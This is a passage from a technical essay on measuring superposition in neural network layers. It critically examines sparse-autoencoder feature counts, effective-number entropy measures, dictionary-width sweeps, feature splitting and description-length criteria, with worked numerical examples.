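A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so the probability that the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first is x^(−d). The median ratio is 2 when d = 1 and 1.07 when d = 10. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d.

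For activations in a plane, the number of features, the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can all differ:

| Activations | Features | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal features that vary independently | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon, features vary independently and are often active together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon, exactly one feature active at a time | 5 | 2 | 1 |
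| Points spread evenly around a circle | 1, if a feature can have two dimensions | 2 | 1 |

In the third row the activations lie on five line segments, and adding more features would add more segments without changing their dimension. If k continuous features are active at a time, and k is at most m, the activations lie on pieces that generally have k dimensions. So intrinsic dimension is closer to the number of features active on one input than to the number the layer represents. Intrinsic dimension is also hard to estimate in practice. With 1,000 features and five active at a time, there are about 8 trillion possible combinations, so a point's nearest neighbours in any realistic sample will usually lie on other pieces.

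Bereska and colleagues compare their SAE-based feature counts for the small language model Pythia-70M with work by Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls through the layers of deep networks. Both profiles peak in the early to middle layers. The similarity is suggestive, but it can't validate a feature count, because the pentagon can have an intrinsic dimension of 1 or 2 while its five features stay the same.

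More recent studies often report both kinds of dimension. *Intention Collapse* (2026) measures the participation ratio of a language model's internal states before it answers. It checks the trends against TwoNN and another nearest-neighbour method, because the states have far more dimensions than there are examples. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) computes the participation ratio and a generalised nearest-neighbour estimate for image models on the same 1,854 pictures.

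Agreement between the two is only a partial check, since noise affects them differently. Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on synthetic data of known dimension and found that it greatly overestimated the dimension when they added noise, which spreads nearby points in every direction. Their alternative averages a corrected participation ratio computed within a small neighbourhood of each point. It recovered the true local dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank.

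## Effective features: the entropy of sparse autoencoder activations

An effective number based on SAE latents can exceed m, and Bereska and colleagues use one to measure superposition. They compute each latent's share of the SAE's total activation, then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which is the effective number of order 1.

### From activations to ψ

The measurement has five steps:

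1. Record the layer's activation vectors on many inputs, typically 10,000.
2. Train an SAE on these vectors. Bereska and colleagues usually gave it four latents per neuron.
3. For each latent i, add up the absolute value of its activation zᵢ over all inputs.
4. Divide each latent's total by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ.
5. Compute the number of effective features, F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), and divide it by the layer's width to get ψ = F/m.

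In convolutional networks, which apply the same neurons at every position in an image, each position counts as a separate input and m is the number of channels.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an SAE with four latents gives these activations on four inputs:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
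| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Share pᵢ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

The entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, so F = 2^1.5 = 2.83 and ψ = 1.41. Latent 4 never activates, so it adds nothing to the entropy. Latent 3 is active twice as often as latent 2 but at half the strength, so the two have equal shares.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of "virtual neurons" the layer simulates. On their reading, a layer with ψ = 1 represents as many features as it can without interference, and a layer with ψ above 1 is in superposition.

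### Why activation magnitude

Bereska and colleagues reject three other quantities for computing the shares. They reject the size of the SAE's weights because a latent can have large weights and never activate, the number of times each latent is active because this ignores how strongly the latent activates, and squared activations because these give too much weight to outliers. In the example, counting activations gives shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and an F of 2.87, while squared activations give an F of 2.46.

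Their main argument for magnitude comes from the SAE's training loss, which for one activation vector h is

‖h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where dⱼ is the dictionary direction of latent j. The second term, the L1 penalty, charges λ for each unit of activation. Bereska and colleagues treat total activation as a limited budget, and argue that training gives each latent a part of it in proportion to the latent's marginal contribution to the reconstruction. If rᵢ is the part of h that the other latents leave unexplained, their formula for an active latent is |zᵢ| = |dᵢ·rᵢ|/λ.

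This formula is wrong. For a direction of length one and a positive zᵢ, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives −2dᵢ·rᵢ + 2zᵢ + λ = 0, and so

zᵢ = dᵢ·rᵢ − λ/2

The penalty therefore subtracts a constant from each active latent. The forum post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same kind of constant reduction for a single on/off feature. This affects F because subtracting a constant changes the shares, whereas dividing every activation by λ would leave them unchanged. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions are active equally often, with strengths of 1 and 0.2. Their true shares are 0.83 and 0.17, so F is 1.57. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's activations are 0.9 and 0.1, and F falls to 1.38. A feature with a strength below 0.1 would have an activation of zero.

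The effect is substantial in practice. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports that SAEs trained on six layers of Pythia-70M produced reconstructions that were on average 11 to 16% shorter than the original activation vectors in all but the last layer. Retraining the decoder without the penalty made larger proportional corrections to weak latents, as the formula predicts, but also to frequent ones, which it does not predict. The error in F could therefore go in either direction. Weakening a latent with a small share makes the shares less even and lowers F, but a weak latent that is active very often can have a large share, and weakening it can raise F.

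The claim about marginal contributions is also wrong. At the optimum, a small increase in any active latent's activation would reduce the squared error at the same rate, λ, however strong the latent is. The total contribution isn't proportional to activation either. For orthogonal directions, removing latent i raises the squared error by zᵢ(zᵢ + λ), which is close to zᵢ² when the penalty is small, so squared activation would better measure what a latent contributes to the reconstruction.

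The only part of the argument left is that pᵢ is exactly latent i's share of the L1 penalty, which was used to train the SAE but not the network under study.

### Why entropy

Bereska and colleagues give several reasons for using entropy to combine the shares. Entropy is the shortest average code length for symbols drawn with probabilities pᵢ. The entropies of independent sources add, and entropy changes smoothly with the shares and is highest when all shares are equal. They also state that adding a feature with a positive share always increases the count, and that only Shannon entropy has all these properties.

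The property about adding features doesn't hold, because a new feature can lower F. If ten latents each have a total activation of 1, F = 10. Adding an eleventh with a total of 90 gives it a share of 0.9 and leaves each of the others with 0.01. F then falls to 1.74, although the layer still represents everything it did before, plus one more feature. A network that acquired one strong, frequent feature during training could therefore appear to have lost most of its features.

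Apart from the one about code length, these properties don't single out Shannon entropy. The logarithm of the participation ratio also adds up for independent sources, changes smoothly and is highest for equal shares. The case for entropy over other effective numbers therefore depends on whether code length is related to the number of neurons a layer needs.

An intermediate order has practical advantages. The effective number of order 0 counts every latent that ever activates, so a latent that fires once by accident gets the same weight as one that fires constantly. This count would also keep rising with more inputs. Entropy gives almost no weight to latents that fire only by accident, and it doesn't need a cut-off.

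### An alphabet size is not a number of neurons

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference. They derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns a source that emits one symbol at a time, with probability pᵢ for symbol i.

By this theorem, a long message of N symbols needs about NH bits, where H is the entropy in bits. This is because nearly all the probability belongs to a limited set of typical messages, and *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains that only these need their own codewords. The formula in *Information as Distinctions* (2013) implies that there are about F^N typical messages. A source with F equally likely symbols would have the same number, so F is an effective alphabet size.

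The number of neurons needed to carry an alphabet depends on how many levels each neuron can distinguish, as well as on the number of symbols. With eight equally likely symbols, F is 8, but each symbol takes only three bits, so a single neuron with eight distinguishable levels could transmit it. Shi and colleagues give the general limit. If m neurons take values between −R and R and a reader can resolve differences of δ, the neurons can transmit at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinct messages. For R = 1 and δ = 0.01, one neuron can transmit 201 distinct symbols.

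A layer also carries several features at once, and the shares don't show which ones occur together. Suppose four on/off features are active equally often, so that F = 4. If no two are ever on together, two dimensions are enough, because arranging the features as two opposite pairs at right angles lets a ReLU readout recover all four without error. F is still 4 if the features vary independently, but the same arrangement then fails whenever both members of a pair are on.

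"Without interference" could instead mean that every feature has a direction orthogonal to all the others. The minimum number of neurons is then the number of features, however rarely each occurs. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with 1,000 interpretable features might need only 50 effective ones if most are rarely active. But 1,000 directions in 50 neurons would have to overlap, and rare activation only keeps the resulting interference small. F therefore gives the least weight to the features that interfere least when a network puts them in superposition.

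### Uneven use hides superposition

Features that differ greatly in how much they are active can make ψ fall well below the number of features per dimension. Assume an ideal SAE with exactly one latent per feature, and let the total activation of the feature ranked i be proportional to 1/i. If c = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, then pᵢ = 1/(ci), and the entropy is

ln c + (1/c) Σᵢ (ln i)/i

For 100 features, c is 5.187 and the sum is 10.554, so the entropy is 1.646 + 2.035 = 3.681 and F = 39.7. For 200 features, c is 5.878 and the sum is 13.977. The entropy is then 1.771 + 2.378 = 4.149, and F = 63.4. In a layer with 100 dimensions:

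| Features | Features per dimension | F | ψ | Participation ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39.7 | 0.40 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 63.4 | 0.63 | 21.1 |
| 400 | 4 | 99.9 | 1.00 | 26.3 |

The 100 features in the first row can all have orthogonal directions, although the virtual-neuron interpretation implies that 40 neurons would be enough. In the second row, the layer must be in superposition, but ψ is well below 1. ψ reaches 1 only at about 400 features.

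A low ψ is therefore not evidence that a layer avoids superposition. A ψ above 1 is more informative. F cannot exceed the number of active latents, so if each latent corresponds to exactly one feature, F > m implies n > m.

Bereska and colleagues illustrate their measure with five features in two neurons and a ψ of 2.5, which requires the five features to have equal shares. Shares are nearly equal in their toy model, since all its features are active equally often and have the same range of values. Shares are probably much less equal in language models. On one layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that shares followed a power law, and 21,000 active latents amounted to 5,600 effective features.

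### Signed features count twice

We can't infer superposition from ψ > 1 if an SAE uses more than one latent for a feature. This can happen when a feature takes both positive and negative values, because ReLU latents are never negative, so each sign needs its own latent.

Take a layer with m = 100 independent features, one per neuron, each distributed symmetrically around zero. An SAE that represents each feature separately needs 200 latents. By symmetry, each has a share of 1/200, so F = 200 and ψ = 2, although the layer has one feature per dimension and no overlap. (One can build any vector in m dimensions from non-negative amounts of only m + 1 directions, but those latents would mix the features together.)

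Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out when this splitting is optimal for a single variable and an SAE with a learned offset in its reconstruction. In the limit of a small L1 penalty, the best SAE uses one latent if the variable is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, and two opposite latents otherwise. It never needs more than two, even if the variable has an isolated cluster of very high values. So if every feature is one-dimensional and has its own latents, splitting can at most double F.

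The decoder offset also affects which features split. With an offset, a feature that always lies between 1 and 3 can split into two latents, one for values above the offset and one for values below it. The SAE used by Bereska and colleagues has no decoder offset, so one latent can represent such a feature, and only features that take both signs need two.

Opposite latents are common in real SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, in SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and GPT-2. For each latent, they looked for another with nearly the opposite direction in both the encoder and the decoder. They scored each pair by multiplying the two cosine similarities, so a perfectly opposite pair scores 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with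 a score above 0.9, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the SAE uses two latents to represent one line.

Splitting a latent with share p into two halves adds p ln 2 to the entropy, which multiplies F by 2^p. If opposite pairs account for 30% of all activation, they multiply F by up to 2^0.3, or 1.23. Dense latents could therefore have a disproportionately large effect for their number, because they are active so often.

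An SAE that allows negative activations avoids the splitting. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the latents with the largest absolute activations, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate learned thresholds for positive and negative values. Since the formula for pᵢ uses absolute values, it would work unchanged with either design, and the 100 signed features would have a ψ of 1.

But signed latents can cause the opposite error. If two rare, unrelated features share a dimension in opposite directions, a signed SAE can represent them with a single latent, giving ψ = 1 instead of 2. The activations alone may not distinguish this case from a single signed feature, so one would need to know what the two directions mean or how the rest of the network uses them.

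### The length of dictionary vectors

The shares also depend on the lengths of the dictionary vectors. A latent contributes zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction, so multiplying its activation by 10 and dividing dᵢ by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Doing this to latent 1 in the worked example changes the totals from 4, 2 and 2 to 40, 2 and 2, and F drops from 2.83 to 1.44. Doubling the activations of latents 2 and 3 and halving their dictionary vectors instead makes all the totals 4 and raises F to 3.

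SAE training normally has to control the lengths of the dictionary vectors anyway. Dorrell notes that it could otherwise reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the vectors. Bricken and colleagues gave every dictionary vector a length of one. A later Anthropic design instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its vector. Dorrell shows that both methods have the same optimal solutions up to scaling. For an SAE trained with the later design, the shares should use ‖dᵢ‖zᵢ in place of zᵢ.

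Bereska and colleagues say their own SAEs have tied weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder use the same vectors, but they don't specify a fixed length for those vectors. Tying makes rescaling harder, because lengthening the decoder vector also lengthens the encoder vector, but rescaling is still possible because the encoder has an offset. Consider a feature that is always 0 or 1 along some direction. When the feature is 1, a vector of length 1 with no offset gives an activation of 1. A vector of length 2 with an offset of −1.5 gives an activation of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the reconstruction is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as before. The longer vector halves the feature's total activation, so the L1 penalty pushes training towards it.

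Even with dictionary vectors of fixed length, F depends on the scale of the layer's activations if λ stays the same. Doubling the two feature strengths from the earlier example to 2 and 0.4 gives latent activations of 1.9 and 0.3, because the penalty still subtracts 0.1 from each. F rises from 1.38 to 1.49, although the next layer could halve its weights and leave the network's output unchanged. One way to correct for this when comparing layers is to rescale each layer's activations to a common average length before training the SAEs with the same λ.

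### What the authors defend

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge many of these dependencies and call F a proxy for representational complexity. They list SAE errors that can raise F, such as latents that correspond to nothing in the network or several latents for one feature, and errors that can lower it, such as merged features and poor reconstruction. They also accept that a latent's magnitude may not reflect its importance to the network and that correlated features don't contribute independently. They say the measure works best when features have balanced importance and worst when importance is extremely skewed.

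They also write that they measure "the effective alphabet size of the network's internal communication channel" and not the number of distinct computational parts. This is closer to what the formula calculates than the claim about a minimum number of neurons. pᵢ is the probability that a unit of latent activation picked at random from the whole sample came from latent i, and F is the effective number of latents it could have come from. ψ therefore measures how widely an SAE spreads its activation over its latents, relative to the width of the layer.

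They defend comparisons made with identical SAE settings, and found that F levelled off as they widened the dictionary if the L1 penalty was strong enough. But identical settings don't remove the effect of uneven feature use. For example, with an ideal SAE, a 100-dimensional layer with 100 equally active features has a ψ of 1. A layer of the same size with 200 features has a lower ψ, 0.63, if the features' activity is proportional to 1/rank.

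Reporting the number of active latents, A, alongside F would expose such cases, because

ψ = (A/m) × (F/A)

The first factor is the number of active latents per dimension, and the second is the evenness of their shares, which is 1 when all are equal. Both factors are 1 for the first layer above, and they are 2 and 0.32 for the second layer. A depends on the number of inputs and on accidental activations, so it should be measured with the same sample size in every layer and perhaps with a minimum activation. Reporting both factors at least shows whether a change in ψ came from the number of latents in use or from how evenly the SAE used them.

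## Estimating the number of features from sparse dictionary width

The simplest estimate of superposition uses only the first factor in ψ, the number of active latents per dimension, A/m. To compute it, one trains a wide SAE, counts the latents that activate on at least one input in a large sample, and divides by the layer's width.

The estimate depends on the dictionary width, D, which the experimenter chooses in advance. An SAE can't have more than D live latents, so the estimate can't exceed D/m, and an SAE no wider than the layer can never indicate superposition. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, gives results for SAEs of six widths, all trained on the same 50,000 vectors. The vectors were 2,048-dimensional gradients rather than a layer's activations, but the counting problem is the same. The SAE with 2,048 latents had 1,497 live ones, or 0.73 per dimension,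 while the SAE with 65,536 latents had 9,228, or 4.5 per dimension.

### What a plateau would mean

The count would be more informative if it stopped growing at some width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes an ideal case in which every feature is either on or off and each latent represents only one feature. Whenever a feature is on, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further, so the best SAE gives one latent to each feature, starting with the most frequent.

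If the layer has n such features, the number of live latents equals D until D reaches n, and then stays at n. The reconstruction error stops falling at the same width. The description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations using the SAE's code, should start to rise around n because a wider dictionary needs longer labels to identify its latents.

Michaud and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, which rules out superposition. If features overlap, interference could blur the plateau even in the ideal case.

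### Live latents keep growing

The number of features found did not plateau in the early sweeps. Bricken and colleagues kept finding new features as they widened the dictionary to 131,072 latents, and concluded that their layer's 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features, which would be at least 20 per neuron.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three much larger SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They identified dead latents using a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The table compares their results with those from *ELROND*. The live counts for Claude are calculated from the published shares.

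| Activations or gradients from | Dictionary width | Live latents | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 1.0 million | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 12 million | 35% |
| Diffusion model (*ELROND*) | 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| Diffusion model (*ELROND*) | 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| Diffusion model (*ELROND*) | 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

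In both sweeps the dictionary width grows 32-fold, while the number of live latents grows about 11-fold for Claude and 6-fold for the diffusion model. Each doubling of the diffusion model's dictionary width, including the last, added between 41% and 49% to the number of live latents, so that number had not plateaued. *ELROND* nevertheless interprets the falling share of live latents as a sign that extra capacity mostly goes unused.

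Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts get a latent. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared each name's frequency in text with whether an SAE had a latent for it. In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1/A, where A is the number of live latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would thus need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

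This relationship suggests why the count doesn't level off. Suppose concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the i-th most common concept has frequency c/i. The cA most common concepts then have a frequency above 1/A, so the number of concepts with their own latent grows in proportion to A. The count would level off only when the network has no rarer concepts left to represent, or when the SAE's training data doesn't mention them.

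The test for dead latents can similarly count working latents for rare concepts as dead. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability 1 in 12 million, it has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. A larger sample would raise the count of live latents without any change to the SAE.

Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. But a missing latent doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the SAE's reconstruction, because several latents can specify a concept together. For example, a latent for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" could together specify New York City.

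### Reconstruction error against width

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a sweep of reconstruction error in 2024, using a single layer of a GPT-4 model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, restate the law they fitted:

error = a·D^(−α) + b

where a, α and b depend on k, the number of latents active at once. The constant b is a floor that no dictionary can get below at that k. With 50 active latents, α was 0.181. Doubling the width therefore removes only about 12% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes 46 times as many latents.

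In the ideal case, the error stops falling at a definite width. When the error follows a power law, it instead approaches its floor gradually, so the curve doesn't give a value of n even when the floor is visible.

The curve also differs between layers. Zaher and colleagues fitted it to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 language models. The exponent was high at the input, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through. They could estimate a floor at only six layers, because most layers had SAEs of just two widths, and the SAEs' training budgets varied with width.

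They then trained SAEs on 150 synthetic datasets, each a single smooth surface with a chosen dimension and curvature. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as width increased, and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest width, which was almost zero for flat surfaces. Every dataset had just one feature if a surface counts as one, yet the slopes and final errors differed widely. So if a real layer's error stops falling as width increases, the cause could be curved features rather than a complete dictionary.

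### Splitting and absorption

Counting live latents would overestimate the number of features if several latents represented the same feature. Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for when several narrower latents replace one latent in a wider SAE. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

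One may not be the right count here. The latent for digits made another digit less likely to come next. This is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The split therefore reflects a real difference in the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of narrow features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the count from the small dictionary is too low.

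*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes feature splitting in which the extra latents represent no new features. Suppose a layer has two on/off features, A and B, and the SAE has one latent for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. It reconstructs the layer as well as an SAE with two latents would, and it activates one latent instead of two when both features are on. But counting live latents gives three features when there are only two. With ten features that can occur in any combination, an SAE with a latent for each combination would have 1,023 latents.

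Absorption happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of "animal" and "bird". Every bird is an animal, so the activation vector for a bird contains both directions. If these are orthogonal and have length one, two separate latents give an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while one latent pointing along their sum gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours one latent for birds and another for all other animals.

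The count is still two, although neither latent represents "animal". But if every animal in the data belongs to one of ten kinds, and each kind has its own latent, the general latent never fires. The layer then has 11 features, "animal" and the ten kinds, but the SAE has only 10 live latents, so absorption can make the count too low. Bricken and colleagues observed a similar gap in a latent for Arabic script, which did not fire on the prefix "al-" in exactly the places where another Arabic-script latent was active.

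### Tiling a curved feature

A feature with two or more dimensions can take up far more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept improving slightly as they added latents, up to dozens, each active on its own arc.

This happens because each added latent lowers the L1 penalty slightly, even though the data haven't changed. A nonnegative combination of the two nearest latents can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly. For a circle of radius 1 and evenly spaced latents of length 1, the two activations add up to 1.27 on average with four latents, 1.05 with eight, and 1.01 with 24.

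An SAE of limited width must then split its latents between refining common curved features and finding rare ones. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on each feature falls as s^(−β), where s is the number of latents representing it. (This α describes feature frequencies, not reconstruction error.) If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width D. If β is smaller, the number grows only as D^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, multiplying the width by ten multiplies the number of features found by only five.

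In one simulation, a single curved feature took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Using the number of live latents as the feature count would have given an estimate about 33 times too high. This problem is not apparent from the error curve, because the total loss follows a power law whether or not a curved feature takes up most of the latents, with exponent α in one case and β in the other.

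Michaud and colleagues don't know which regime real SAEs are in. They measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of some Gemma SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency follows a power law in rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74. They interpret this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent is one feature. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which makes α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. That would suggest the harmless regime, at least over the range they measured. Splitting and tiling also change the firing rates, so neither estimate of α is reliable.

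The best evidence against extensive tiling comes from another experiment, in which they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension of the feature. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires when its input exceeds a fixed threshold. A latent that covers 15 degrees on either side of its direction at distance 1 covers 61 degrees at distance 2 and never fires at distance 0.5, so it can't cover the same narrow arc at every distance. Features in real networks vary in intensity, so this case may be the more realistic one.

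But it may not apply to every SAE design. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU latents and a variant with a learned jump. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active latents, and these can stay the same when a point's distance from the origin changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that TopK latents divide such surfaces by angle, and that SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1-8B represent curved features with groups of latents that each respond to one region. This is evidence that tiling occurs in language models, but not that it uses up most of a dictionary.

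If many latents tile a single feature, some should have nearly identical directions. In several SAEs for Gemma 2, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-identical pairs, but these could be duplicates rather than evidence of tiling, because the L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

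### A plateau that depends on the penalty

Bereska and colleagues did find a plateau in their feature count. They tested whether the count keeps growing with dictionary size, as the measured length of a coastline grows when the ruler gets shorter, a comparison they make themselves. Their network had 64 hidden neurons and learned a parity task. The input contains three groups of four bits and a signal that selects one group, and the network must decide whether the selected group has an odd number of ones. They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents (0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons) at L1 penalties of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

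With penalties of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

This test used F, the effective number from the previous section, as its count. F can level off while the number of live latents keeps growing. Suppose 100 latents have equal shares of the activation, and a wider dictionary adds 900 latents that together take 1% of it. The number of live latents rises from 100 to 1,000, but F rises only to 108.

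The penalty also affects the height of the plateau, because an L1 penalty of λ removes any feature whose strength is at or below λ/2. Suppose a layer has 100 orthogonal features, all equally frequent, and feature i has strength 1/i. A penalty of 0.01 keeps all 100 features, a penalty of 0.1 keeps 19, and a penalty of 1 keeps only the first. If each surviving feature has one latent, the live count levels off perfectly at all three penalties, at 100, 19 and 1 respectively.

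A plateau in width therefore shows only that the dictionary is wide enough for the chosen penalty. For the plateau's height to reflect a property of the network, it would also have to stay the same over a wide range of penalties, after rescaling the activations to a standard size. The suppression at a penalty of 10 and the growth at 0.01 show that this fails at both extremes. A stable range in between would still be informative, but a plateau isn't evidence that the count is real if the penalty was chosen to produce it.

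Bereska and colleagues chose the parity task because it limits the number of meaningful features, but the task doesn't determine a single number. One could count the 15 input entries, add the three parities to get 18, or count all 48 combinations of a selected group and the values of its four bits. A plateau at any of these numbers would have a plausible interpretation.

### Choosing the width by description length

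Description length offers a way to choose the width and the sparsity together. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending each activation vector to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active latent, the message must contain its value, which takes B bits, and its label, which takes log₂ D bits. With k active latents, the length is at most about

k(B + log₂ D)

Widening the dictionary makes each label longer but usually allows fewer active latents for the same error. For an SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and B = 7, the message takes 1,405 bits. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the message only if k falls below about 62.

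Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this SAE, which was trained on GPT-2, with two extremes:

| Code for one GPT-2 activation vector | Active entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations, without an SAE | 768 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which comes from multiplying the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for the label, although its formula adds them. With this corrected, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

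The calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. At 8 bits per number, 25,000 directions with 768 entries each take 154 million bits. This adds only 1.5 bits per vector when the sample has 100 million vectors, but over 15,000 when it has 10,000. On a small sample, leaving out the decoder therefore favours dictionaries that are too wide.

Ayonrinde and colleagues select an SAE by fixing an acceptable error and training SAEs of many widths and sparsities that meet it. They round the activations as coarsely as the error allows, then pick the SAE that gives the shortest code. On images of handwritten digits, the narrow dictionaries had latents for small dots and fragments, and the widest had latents resembling whole digits. The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose latents resembled pen strokes. The number of dead latents began to increase at a similar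 width, though Ayonrinde and colleagues didn't test this systematically.

The shortest code doesn't necessarily have one latent per feature. In the example with features A and B, suppose each is on for 10% of inputs. If they are independent, two latents need 0.938 bits per input and three need 0.954, so minimising description length correctly gives two. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, two latents still need 0.938 bits but three need only 0.685, so it gives three latents for two features. Minimising description length therefore limits splitting only when the features are weakly correlated.

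Results on other data are mixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite earlier synthetic experiments by Anthropic in which an entropy measure changed direction at the correct number of features. But Bricken and colleagues found that total information on their small language model did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the latents were, and they stopped using it as a guide.

Later work has taken up the idea of SAEs as codes more than the selection rule. Bereska and colleagues present F as an extension of that idea, but F doesn't measure the length of a message. Recent sweeps have chosen widths for practical reasons, so those widths aren't estimates of the number of features. *ELROND* chose one latent per dimension because that used the dictionary most fully. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that outline structures in medical images, compared 8, 16 and 32 latents per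 dimension and chose 16 as a compromise between overly broad latents and a dictionary full of fragments and dead entries.

### When a sweep gives a lower bound

A live count can still support a lower bound on n if one corrects it for duplication. Suppose each live latent belongs to a group of g latents that share one feature. Weighting each latent by 1/g and summing the weights counts each of these features once, so n is at least A times the average of 1/g. For example, if half the latents are unsplit and the other half come in groups of ten, the average is 0.55. One could estimate this average from a random sample of latents, but would have to search the whole dictionary for the other members of each latent's group, because a small sample from millions would almost never include two latents from the same group.

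This bound requires deciding which latents represent the same feature, and the base64 example shows how debatable that can be. It also requires excluding latents that correspond to nothing in the network. The lower bound still holds if the SAE missed or merged features, since those errors only cause an undercount.

The claim that n exceeds m can hold even if the latent count greatly overstates the number of features. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the forum discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* contains guesses of about 12,000 and 8,200 dimensions. With 12 million live latents, that would be roughly 1,000 or 1,500 live latents per dimension. Even if tiling inflated the count 33-fold, as in the simulation, there would still be at least 30 features per dimension. The inflation could be larger than that, so the evidence for superposition is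 much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

Without an estimate of the duplication, a sweep gives only a curve of live latents against width for one SAE design, penalty and sample size. The curve rises roughly as D^0.7 for Claude and D^0.5 for the diffusion model. These exponents describe how the SAEs used their extra latents, and neither can be converted into a number of features.

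## How the measures depend on the choice of feature basis

Measures of superposition depend on two choices that a network's behaviour doesn't determine. The first is the coordinate system for a layer's activations, which affects the angles between feature directions. The second is which properties of the input count as separate features, which affects the number of features, n.

### The same network in different coordinates

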